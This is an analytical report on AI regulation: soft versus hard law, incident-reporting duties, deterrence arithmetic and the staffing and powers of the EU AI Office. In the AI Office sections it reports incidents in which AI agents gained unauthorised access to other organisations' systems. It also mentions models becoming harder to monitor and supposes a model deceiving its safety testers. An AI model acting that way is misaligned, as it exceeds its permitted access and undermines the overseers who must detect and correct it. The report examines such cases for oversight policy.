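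Mandatory wording can also either prohibit something or require steps to reduce a harm. In the EU, 28 of 29 prohibitions use direct language such as "shall not". Japan and Taiwan mainly require steps, and an actor that takes them has met its obligation even if the harm still occurs. For example, a service that must label synthetic videos has complied once it labels them, even if a labelled video still deceives voters. The same service would have broken a ban on deceiving voters with synthetic video.

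Schwab and colleagues also recorded what backing each of the 181 recommendations has. Governments made 56 of them as commitments in strategies or action plans. Another 32 are "comply-or-explain" benchmarks, under which an organisation follows the advice or justifies not doing so. The body that issued these benchmarks has enforcement powers, and according to the study they are the only recommendations with an enforcement route. They make up 8 percent of all the provisions. More than half of the recommendations have no backing beyond the issuing body's authority to publish them.

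The figure of 32 is hard to reconcile with the 55 recommendations that the study labels "enforceable soft law". Both labels depend on whether the issuing body has enforcement powers, yet at least 23 of the 55 have no enforcement route. This may be because a body can have powers over an organisation without being able to use them to enforce a particular piece of advice. Anyone who cites the study should state which count they use, since the larger is 70 percent higher.

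### When guidance binds in practice

Guidance from financial supervisors can put pressure on companies even without legal force. Schwab and colleagues found five such texts, from the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Israel and India. None creates a statutory duty, but 15 of their 21 provisions count as enforceable soft law. India's text contains none of the 15 because it is an advisory committee's report, not an instruction from the supervisor.

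Guidance with little legal force can still influence a bank because of the bank's relationship with its supervisor. A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor already monitors it and has a mandate to prevent the harms the guidance covers. A bank that ignores the guidance can expect questions at its next supervisory contact. An expert who reviewed the findings on the Emirates said that a licensed institution risks its licence if it disregards the central bank's 2026 guidance on AI. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, such guidance has low obligation but strong delegation, a combination they describe as almost non-existent between states.

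The count of 15 is weaker evidence than it looks because it follows largely from the study's coding rule. The study labels a recommendation "enforceable" if the issuing body has enforcement powers, which financial supervisors normally have. It did not observe whether banks changed their conduct. South Korea's guidelines, for instance, are voluntary and attach no consequence to a failure to report an AI incident. Supervisors also have influence only over the firms they license. A bank may have to check a model before using it, but the guidance puts no comparable pressure on a developer that the supervisor does not regulate.

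Japan is a similar case, but without a licence. The dataset contains no Japanese hard law on general-purpose AI, but Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI is written almost entirely as requirements. Suppliers go through check sheets and are verified before release and again after a major update to the model. A supplier that refuses may lose the contract, so the guideline has commercial force only over companies that sell to the government.

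Culture may extend that influence. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of government guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers for national security, which did not name its target, although everyone understood who it was. Another expert said that Chile's consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

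These accounts come from a few interviews, and the Chilean businesses may have had other reasons to label their chatbots. Still, they contain information that can't be found by reading legal texts. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their coding would have missed the Japanese practice without the interview.

The analyst should keep Japan's grade for obligation low even though suppliers obey, because raising it would mix legal force with compliance. Japan could then no longer serve as evidence that companies sometimes comply without a legal duty. The analyst should record the practical pressure separately, along with its source, whether a licence, a contract or the expectation that companies follow ministries.

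### The objection that grading is subjective

Some lawyers reject degrees of legal force because they hold that a text either is law or is not. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, noted that scholars had not reached consensus on soft law although the concept had existed for years. An analyst can avoid having to settle this dispute by first recording whether a legal duty exists, as a yes or no, and then adding the three grades, which readers who reject degrees can ignore.

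In practice, two careful people may grade the same clause differently. Abbott and colleagues concede that none of the three dimensions can be fully measured, and that precision is difficult to measure "except in a gross sense". They criticise an earlier scholar who scored treaties on a four-point scale of "concreteness" without explaining what the four points meant.

Double coding reduces the problem. Two people grade every text separately, using the same written criteria, and compare their results before discussing them. Golpayegani and colleagues did something similar when two team members, experts in law and computer science, independently labelled the topics their software had found and then worked towards a consensus. Different training is useful because two lawyers might overlook the same things.

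The analyst should also report how often the graders agreed before their discussion. Five texts and three dimensions give 15 grades, so agreement on 12 is 80 percent. Some of that would happen by luck: two people who chose at random among three grades would agree a third of the time. A common correction, *Cohen's kappa*, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance:

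(0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.70

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 15 grades, the result is unstable because changing one grade moves the raw agreement by almost seven percentage points.

High agreement between graders does not prove that the grades are right, since both may misread a clause in the same way. The analyst should therefore publish the reason for each grade and the wording it depends on, so that a reader can dispute one grade without rejecting the whole table and check whether changing it would alter the order. For example, if the Convention's delegation were low instead of moderate, its sum would drop from 3 to 2 and the order would stay the same. If only the Code's precision were changed, from high to moderate, the Code would tie with the Convention.

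## Checking whether a duty can be enforced as written

A regulator can have a binding rule and still be unable to show that anyone broke it. Schwab and colleagues look for this weakness in duties to report serious AI incidents. In their test, an enforceable duty has four elements:

- an addressee, the body that must receive the report
- a trigger, the event that makes a report due
- a time limit
- a consequence for failing to report

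A workplace rule that staff "must report serious accidents promptly" fails most of this test. It omits who receives the report, when a report is late and what happens to someone who doesn't report, and the word "serious" is the only guide to which accidents count.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that a duty lacking any one element "cannot be enforced in practice". They also treat each element as depending on the one before it, because legislators have to define a serious incident before they can say when the time limit starts.

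### Six texts compared

The table applies the test to three EU texts, one Korean text, one Brazilian text and the companies' Seoul pledge. The entries for the Korean and Brazilian texts are based on descriptions by Schwab and colleagues.

| Text | Addressee | Trigger | Time limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities, or the AI Office for providers it supervises directly | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | Fines under the Act |
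| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Open: "without undue delay" | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Same as Article 55 | Listed harms in which the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, "save in exceptional circumstances" | None of its own |
| South Korea's financial-sector guidelines | Financial supervisor | AI incident that could become systemic | Open: "immediately" | None |
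| Brazil's resolution for its courts | Another public body | Adverse event involving generative AI in the judiciary | 72 hours | Corrective action |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, information sharing | "Trusted actors", possibly including home governments | None | None | None |

The easiest element to specify is who must receive a report, and even the Seoul commitments partly do so. But the information companies promise to share is mainly about how they carry out their safety policies, and no particular event requires them to report. Brazil's resolution names a recipient, but the courts report to another part of the same state, so the duty doesn't make them accountable to anyone outside the state.

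What triggers the reporting duty is harder to establish. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, some providers, including makers of medical devices and companies with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, report only the fundamental-rights cases. An analyst therefore has to read those other laws before concluding that an injury caused by a medical AI system would go unreported.

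The definition also refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 is about models. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code of Practice bridges that gap by covering harm that a model's involvement led to "directly or indirectly". The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not list, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned).

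Reporting deadlines depend on how severe the harm is. Suppose a high-risk system that controls part of a power grid fails, and its provider learns of the incident on 1 March 2028. Under Article 73, the provider would have to report it by 3 March if the failure seriously and irreversibly disrupted the grid, by 11 March if someone died, and by 16 March if the failure seriously damaged property. These are the latest dates allowed, and the provider must report as soon as it establishes a reasonably likely link between the system and the harm. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

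The Code's reporting period can start later than the one in Article 73 because it runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement rather than the day it hears of the incident. A developer that reads about a power failure on 1 March but discovers its model's role on 20 March would have until 22 March to report it. The developer updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

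The consequence of breaching a duty is often set out in a different clause from the duty itself. Article 73 contains no penalty, and Schwab and colleagues count the Act's administrative fines as its consequence. The connection is less direct than their coding suggests, because the fines for high-risk systems cover a list of provider duties in Article 16, which includes having procedures for reporting serious incidents but does not mention Article 73. A national authority that wanted to punish a single missed report might have to rely on its own country's general penalty rules. A breach of Article 55(1)(c) can be fined more directly, because Article 101 covers any breach of the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

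### How rare complete duties are

Schwab and colleagues made 105 records on incident reporting, 27 of operative provisions and 78 of confirmed absences. The 27 provisions include recommendations as well as duties. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although France and Germany have one through EU law. The United Arab Emirates has 32 provisions in the study's other areas but none on incident reporting.

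Only three of the 27 provisions contain both a time limit and a consequence: Article 73, the clause that extends its deadlines to providers reporting directly to the AI Office, and the Brazilian resolution. Nineteen state no consequence. The other eight appear to be three provisions with EU fines, two Brazilian provisions with corrective orders, one Indian provision under which online platforms can lose their legal protection, and two Indian texts that deliberately reject penalties.

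Only nine of the 27 duties are addressed to providers, the companies that build models, and only three of those nine, all European, are binding and in force. The sample doesn't include California's incident rules. The most complete duty in the EU has had little to apply to so far, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

Many countries have instead added AI to an existing reporting channel, such as one for cyberattacks or money laundering. This gives them a known recipient and a working procedure, but the duty to report still depends on the channel's original trigger. A model could fail badly without causing a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction, and then nobody would have to report it. Israel avoided this problem by telling financial firms, in its money laundering guidance, to file a report when suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

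Schwab and colleagues also found that no body is responsible for combining reports, so no one is assigned to deal with a fault that becomes visible only across several developers' models. This slightly overstates the problem in the EU, where Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident. The Commission could therefore compare incidents. The article does not require it to compare them, although draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) describes spotting harmful patterns early as a purpose of national reporting.

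### Who would notice a breach

A fine deters nobody who expects to go unnoticed. For AI prohibitions, Schwab and colleagues recorded whether the text provides any way of detecting a breach. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 56 percent say nothing about who would notice one. That leaves about 56 prohibitions:

- Over half of them rely on the regulated company or body to monitor itself.
- Another 30 percent provide for some form of detection without naming who is responsible.
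- The last 14 percent name an outside monitor, such as the police in Taiwan or a ministry buying AI in Japan.

Only about eight of the 127 prohibitions name someone other than the regulated party. Absolute prohibitions, the strictest kind, most often lack a means of detection, with 27 of the 39 providing none.

Breaches of those 27 could still be detected. Many absolute bans are in criminal statutes, which rarely specify who will discover the crime because police and victims do that under other laws. The AI Act also has general complaint routes outside its individual bans. Under Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, any person or organisation can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach. Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the European Commission about the model's provider, and the Commission lists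 failures to report serious incidents among the possible grounds.

Complaints work better for breaches that outsiders can notice. A job applicant may notice that an employer is using banned emotion recognition in interviews, but hardly anyone outside a developer would know that a model's weights had been copied and that the developer had not reported it. The company that must report an incident usually also holds most of the evidence that a report was due. The Code reduces the reliance on that company a little by having signatories search police reports, news coverage and incident databases, and tell outsiders how to report incidents to them. But the signatory still decides how to interpret the information.

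### Whether one missing element is enough to defeat a duty

Schwab and colleagues' claim is most convincing for the trigger. If no event makes a report due, as under the Seoul commitments, a company that never reports has done nothing wrong. A missing addressee is also serious, but a government can fix it by designating an authority.

An analyst needs to search beyond the document that states a duty before recording that a breach has no consequence. India has two cybersecurity guidelines with a six-hour reporting limit, and the study's totals imply that it found no consequence in either. But the six-hour duty comes from directions by India's computer emergency agency, and disobeying them is an offence under Indian law. Schwab and colleagues looked beyond Article 73 to find the EU's fines, so a fair comparison would also look beyond the Indian guidelines.

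EU regulators and courts already work with open time limits, so the argument that a duty without a stated period "has no point at which it can be breached", and that Article 55(1)(c) therefore fails the test despite its fine, goes too far. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives companies 72 hours, where feasible, to tell the authority about a breach of personal data. If the risk to the people affected is high, companies must also tell them "without undue delay", with no limit in hours. Breaching this second duty can still cost a company €10 million or 2 percent of its turnover. The GDPR's recitals explain that the acceptable delay depends on how grave the breach is and how it affects people.

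Securities law is similar. EU rules require listed companies to publish inside information "as soon as possible". In *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), an investor had sued the carmaker for announcing its chief executive's departure too late. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with the case without needing a deadline in days, ruling that an intermediate step towards such a departure can be precise enough to count as inside information.

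Fixed time limits also lead to disputes, usually about when the period began. In 2020 the Irish data protection regulator fined Twitter €450,000, partly for a late notice under the 72-hour rule. Twitter's Irish company had notified the regulator about a day after learning of the breach. The regulator held that the company should have known several days earlier, because its American parent was already handling the problem. Article 73 and the Code could lead to the same dispute, because their time limits also run from when a company "becomes aware".

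When a reporting deadline has no fixed number of days, the regulator cannot be certain whether a moderate delay breaks the rule. A developer that learned on 1 March that its model had contributed to a death and told the AI Office on 1 June could hardly defend the 92-day delay. A 12-day delay would be much harder to punish, particularly because the Commission must show intent or negligence. The Code's ten-day limit for reporting a death could serve as a benchmark, although it does not bind companies that have not signed the Code.

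An open time limit can also be stricter than a fixed one, because a company given 15 days may feel free to use all of them. Article 73 therefore requires companies to report immediately and also sets a final deadline.

It is therefore better to record the time limit as fixed, open or absent than as present or missing. Article 55(1)(c) then counts as an enforceable duty, although it is uncertain exactly when a report becomes late. The Korean guidelines still fail the test, but because they set no consequence for failing to report, not because they use the word "immediately". A duty that passes the test may still go unenforced, since enforcement also depends on whether the authority receiving the reports can act on them.

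### The case for reporting without penalties

The two Indian texts that reject penalties do so to encourage disclosure. India's AI governance guidelines set out plans for a national incident database to which organisations can report without fear of punishment. A committee of the country's central bank recommends a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to reports from financial firms. The reasoning is that the people closest to a failure know most about it and will hide it if they could be punished for reporting it.

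Aviation provides the best-known support for this view. Since 1976 the American space agency NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report errors and close calls, and NASA removes their names before analysing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. The system has collected more than two million reports, including many about events that caused no harm and that the FAA might otherwise never have heard of.

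The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years cannot claim it. The number of reports cannot measure how often something goes wrong, because people choose whether to send one.

EU aviation law requires airlines and their staff to report listed safety events, normally within 72 hours, and requires member states to set penalties for breaking the rules. It also restricts the use of a report against the employee who made it, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. The law therefore protects people who report a mistake but still allows penalties for concealing one. The Indian texts also remove the penalty for failing to report, which aviation's experience supports only for voluntary reports.

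The comparison with AI is weaker in other respects. Crash investigators have wreckage, radar data and flight recorders, so an airline can't easily hide an accident, but an AI developer may hold the only logs. A pilot who reports also gains personal protection from the regulator, while a company that reports may still face lawsuits and bad publicity even if the regulator is lenient.

The EU's arrangement for general-purpose models partly resembles aviation's. Signatories of the Code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but failing to report one can lead to a fine under the Act. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, compares this with the GDPR, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, and doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The EU's arrangement protects a developer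 less than aviation's protects a pilot, because the AI Office could still fine the developer for poor security that its own report revealed.

Leniency makes most sense for near misses, which leave no victim to complain and little other evidence. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report them, but near misses fell outside their definition, so they may have missed some such duties. The Korean guidelines come closest to such a duty, since they ask financial firms to report incidents that "may occur". Under the Code, a near miss reaches the AI Office quickly only if the developer decides that it seriously undermines the earlier case for the model's safety, and a developer that fears a fine has a reason to decide that it does not.

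## Measuring an enforcer's capacity, with the EU AI Office as the case

An authority's enforcement capacity has seven parts: legal powers, staff, budget, technical skill, access to information, independence and political backing. Outsiders can check an indicator for each part, but no indicator measures its part completely.

| Part | Indicator | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Articles that let the authority demand documents, test products, order changes and fine, with their starting dates | Disputes over how far the powers extend |
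| Staff | Filled supervisory posts, compared with the number of companies to supervise | The mix of lawyers, engineers and administrators |
| Budget | Yearly spending on supervision, and who decides it | Help from other authorities |
| Technical skill | Evaluations the authority has run or can commission | The quality of those evaluations |
| Access to information | Share of known incidents that the authority heard about before the public did | Incidents nobody has discovered |
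| Independence | Who appoints the head and who approves a fine | Informal pressure |
| Political backing | Whether leaders fund the authority, keep to its deadlines and defend its cases | Support that fades once a case becomes costly |

Reporting the seven parts separately is better than adding them into one score, because strength in one rarely makes up for a gap in another. A food inspectorate with 500 inspectors but no right to enter kitchens sees only what restaurant owners choose to show it. If it had every legal right but no laboratory, it could collect samples but not test them.

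### When the threat of a fine is enough

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated offenders as people who weigh what they gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. For a company that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, this gives a simple condition. The company complies when

C < p × F

where C is the cost of compliance, p is the probability that a breach leads to a penalty, and F is the size of the penalty.

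A hypothetical model provider with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of 3 percent, or €300 million. Compliance would cost it €40 million, including losses from delayed product launches. If the Commission always imposed the maximum, the company would comply only if it put the probability of a penalty above 40/300, or about 13 percent.

A penalised company can also lose customers and access to the market. Suppose that any penalty would cost this provider €150 million in contracts, and that one in five would also shut it out of the EU for a year, costing it €500 million in profit. The risk of exclusion then adds an average of €100 million to the loss from each penalty. The table gives the expected loss from a breach.

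| Probability of a penalty | Fine only | Fine and lost contracts | Fine, lost contracts and risk of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €3 million | €4.5 million | €5.5 million |
| 5% | €15 million | €22.5 million | €27.5 million |
| 10% | €30 million | €45 million | €55 million |
| 20% | €60 million | €90 million | €110 million |
| 50% | €150 million | €225 million | €275 million |

At a probability of 10 percent, the fine alone does not deter the company, but the fine and the lost contracts together do. With all three losses, the company complies at any probability above about 7 percent.

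The maximum fine can make an enforcer look stronger than it is, since authorities often fine well below it. If the Commission fined this provider €30 million, a tenth of the maximum, and the company lost nothing else, breaking the rule would cost less than complying, even if a fine were certain.

The probability of a penalty also depends on several steps. Somebody has to notice the breach, the authority has to open a case and prove it, and the decision has to survive in court. If the chances are 50, 50, 60 and 80 percent, the overall probability is only 12 percent:

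0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12

The expected fine is then €36 million, just under the cost of compliance. Raising the chance that somebody notices from 50 to 75 percent lifts the expected fine to €54 million, which is enough to deter. Better information here has the same effect as a 50 percent larger fine. More staff raise the chance of opening a case, and technical skill raises the chance of proving it.

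Becker's condition leaves out a lot. A company that pays a fine must still comply, so a breach often only postpones the cost of compliance, and the saving is smaller than €40 million. The managers who gain from an early launch may have left by the time the company is fined. Many companies obey the law because it is the law, or because their customers insist on it. Companies also have to guess the probability of a fine, and with little enforcement history, one early case could change their guesses considerably. The fine depends on turnover and the gravity of the breach, so it may be far smaller than the harm a dangerous model does to others. The calculation is more useful for comparing reforms than for predicting what a particular company will do.

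### How a case against a model provider proceeds

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office exercises them on its behalf. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the main ones as demanding information under Article 91, evaluating models under Article 92, requiring corrective measures under Article 93 and fining under Article 101. Suppose a whistleblower reports that a provider of a model with systemic risk has much weaker cybersecurity than its documents claim. The case could proceed as follows:

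1. The Commission requests documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance (Article 91). The request states its legal basis and purpose, a deadline, and the fines for an incorrect or misleading answer. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company.
2. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model (Article 92). It must first consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including the source code.
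3. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk (Article 93). It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.
4. The Commission can fine the provider (Article 101) after sending it preliminary findings and hearing its response. The provider can go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

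The Commission can fine a company before the last step. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that refusing a request for information, denying access for an evaluation or ignoring a required measure is punishable in itself. Obstruction is much easier to prove than poor security, because the AI Office only has to show that the company did not answer. In Becker's terms, the probability of a penalty is far higher for refusing to answer than for the original breach, while the maximum fine is the same.

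The third step depends heavily on technical skill. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation supports the concern, so an AI Office that cannot run a convincing evaluation loses much of this power.

Withdrawal also has limits as a remedy. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is now using another. Pandit suggested that regulators spell out which safeguards they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the provider fixes the problem.

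Lawyers disagree about whether these powers cover models still in testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus, because the Act is a product law centred on placing products on the market. Until a court decides, the powers are best recorded as clear for released models and disputed for unreleased ones.

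### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

When the powers took effect, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator. The AI Office used the first of these powers three weeks later, on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office sent model providers a "Simple request for information", with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

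On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some requests concerned the security and risks of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training content.

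The next known requests followed safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had gained access to other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed in a speech on 14 October that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but she did not name the companies.

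This sequence is a small example of what legal force adds. The companies could decide how much to send while the exchange was voluntary, but an incomplete answer to a formal request can lead to a fine. Neither side has published the formal answers, so the sequence does not show whether they were better than the voluntary ones.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

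By late November, the only known formal steps against model providers were requests for information. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked for "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify the computing power and test results that providers report, because the strictest duties depend on the providers' own declarations.

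The lack of fines after less than four months is weak evidence of incapacity. The Commission opened its case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and fined the company in December 2025. At a similar pace, the first fine under the AI Act's model rules would come in 2028. The number and quality of evaluations under Article 92 would be a better early indicator, because the AI Office can complete them much sooner.

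The Digital Omnibus put the AI Office in charge of certain AI systems as well as models, but the rules for the resulting enforcement proceedings were still in draft in November 2026. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute supports the draft's limitation periods and its safeguards for access to the case file, and asks for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information.

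### Staff, budget and technical skill

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that two months later the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40. The two figures probably refer to the same unit, and the difference could be rounding or a few new hires.

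In 2025 the Commission said that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on innovation, policy and other tasks, so this figure doesn't measure the size of the enforcement effort. Any comparison with other bodies has to state which staff it counts.

| Body | Staff | Main task | Powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, evaluation unit | 36 (July 2026) | Evaluating general-purpose models | Can use the Commission's powers under the AI Act |
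| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | Testing advanced models and researching their risks | None to demand access or order changes |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | More than 200 (end of 2024) | Enforcing data protection law, including against many large technology companies | Can investigate, order changes and fine |

The British institute's technical staff is roughly three times the size of the entire EU unit, but the institute cannot force a developer to do anything. The Irish regulator is larger still, but it handles thousands of complaints a year against organisations of every size. A fairer measure is staff per supervised company. The evaluation unit has 36 people for 30 providers, or about one each. If only six of those providers had models with systemic risk and the unit worked on nothing else, it would have six people for each of the six.

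Headcount also limits how many evaluations the office can run. If one thorough evaluation took six people three months, 36 people could complete at most 24 a year. But they also have to read documents, answer complaints and prepare legal cases. If these tasks took two-thirds of their time, they could complete at most eight evaluations a year, and a single developer may release several models in a year.

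In the summer of 2026, eight think tanks asked the Commission to increase enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). AI Founders expects the office to act selectively until then, mostly in response to complaints. That is plausible, but many regulators with far more staff also choose their cases this way.

Budgets are harder to compare because the Commission's published figures do not clearly separate model supervision from the AI Office's other work. One specific item is a 2025 tender, worth about €9 million, for outside technical help with AI safety. The British institute's annual budget for all its work was about £66 million (roughly €77 million) in 2025. The tender is only one part of the EU's spending, so comparing the two amounts gives only a rough idea of scale.

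An enforcer's capacity also depends on who funds it. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms pay the Commission a yearly supervision fee of up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income. The AI Act has no equivalent for model providers, so the EU budget has to fund any additional posts at the AI Office. A fee would protect the office from budget cuts, but it would also give companies a reason to dispute how the Commission calculates it, as Meta and TikTok have done under the Digital Services Act.

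The AI Office can make up for some of the skills it lacks by hiring outsiders. Schwab and colleagues report that METR, an American organisation that tests advanced models, has a contract to help the office with methods for assessing loss-of-control risk. The contract is one of five, each covering a different systemic risk. Mätzler writes that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Scientific Panel of independent experts can alert the office to a systemic risk, but the panel is new. It first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

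Contractors bring skills that the Commission would struggle to hire at civil service pay. They can also have conflicts of interest, since the few organisations able to test frontier models usually depend on developers for access. The AI Office still needs enough experts of its own to judge a contractor's work and defend it in court.

### Dependence on the regulated company

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Benifei called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

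Benifei is a politician who wants stronger enforcement, and his complaint concerns a time when the AI Office could not yet demand documents. However, the duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025. If Benifei is right, the Office learned about the incident when everyone else did, so it could not investigate before the company had written its own account.

In a clearer case, according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required on a May 2026 incident involving the software repository RubyGems. The Commission may have difficulty fining a failure that was complete before its power to fine began on 2 August, though one that continued after that date would be easier to punish.

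Both incidents affected an outside organisation, so someone other than OpenAI was likely to notice eventually. If a developer discovered that its model had deceived the company's own safety testers, no outside organisation would be in a position to notice. An authority's record on public incidents is therefore weak evidence of how many private ones it misses.

The AI Office takes complaints from the public and from companies that build on a model, and it has opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with a provider. The tool is probably the most valuable channel for learning about incidents inside a company, because complaints rely on what outsiders can see. If the office published how many complaints and tips lead to a formal request, that number would be a good indicator of whether these channels work.

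Formal requests only partly reduce this dependence. The AI Office can ask a company how many incidents it has had, but it must either believe the answer or have a way to check it. The threat of a fine for misleading information helps mainly when the office can compare the answer with another source, such as a whistleblower, a victim's records or its own tests.

### Independence and political backing

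The AI Office is part of the European Commission and has no legal independence from it. The Commission is a political body that also promotes the European AI industry, and the AI Office works on innovation as well as enforcement. EU data protection law, by contrast, requires each national data protection authority to act with complete independence, so a minister may not tell it which cases to pursue. The AI Act also requires its national authorities to act independently, but it does not give the AI Office the same independence from the Commission.

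Ties to political leaders can help an enforcer. The Commission can negotiate with foreign governments, defend a decision in public and draw on the lawyers who handle its competition cases. But commissioners may also delay a justified case because of a trade dispute. Outsiders can look for unexplained differences between the AI Office's findings and the Commission's decisions, but only if the findings become public.

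Signs of political backing are mixed. Uuk reports in the October newsletter that Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the Act despite American opposition to international AI regulation. But the EU postponed the high-risk duties just before they were due to begin. According to the same newsletter, the New York Times found from more than 20 interviews that staff and budget limits have hampered enforcement, and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues have yet to decide whether to regulate AI more strictly.

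The newsletter also reports criticism from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party. He said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology.

The Commission has answered its critics mainly by pointing to its legal powers. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The reply at another briefing the following week was that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, Soares reports. The EU's position, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), is that the law is powerful enough because it threatens companies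 with massive fines or even bans. Virkkunen repeated on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

These replies address doubts about the law but not the complaint about resources. The Commission can have the right to recall a model but too few engineers to show that a recall is justified. "Fully enforced" is also an exaggeration, because most duties on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Benifei agrees with the Commission that the legal powers are sufficient, but told Soares that the Commission must still give the AI Office "the political backing, resources, and technical expertise" to act immediately.

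### National authorities

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities are responsible for most other AI systems, including most software that sorts job applications or decides on credit. The Act required each member state to designate these authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高.

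A government may have chosen an authority but failed to notify it, or may have notified one that has no staff. An analyst should therefore check, for each country, whether a national law gives the authority its powers, whether the authority has a budget and whether it has opened a case.

When the Act's transparency rules took effect across the EU on 2 August 2026, the Danish government had not settled which authorities would supervise them. According to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), the previous government had introduced a bill to set up the supervision, but it lapsed because of the March election. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

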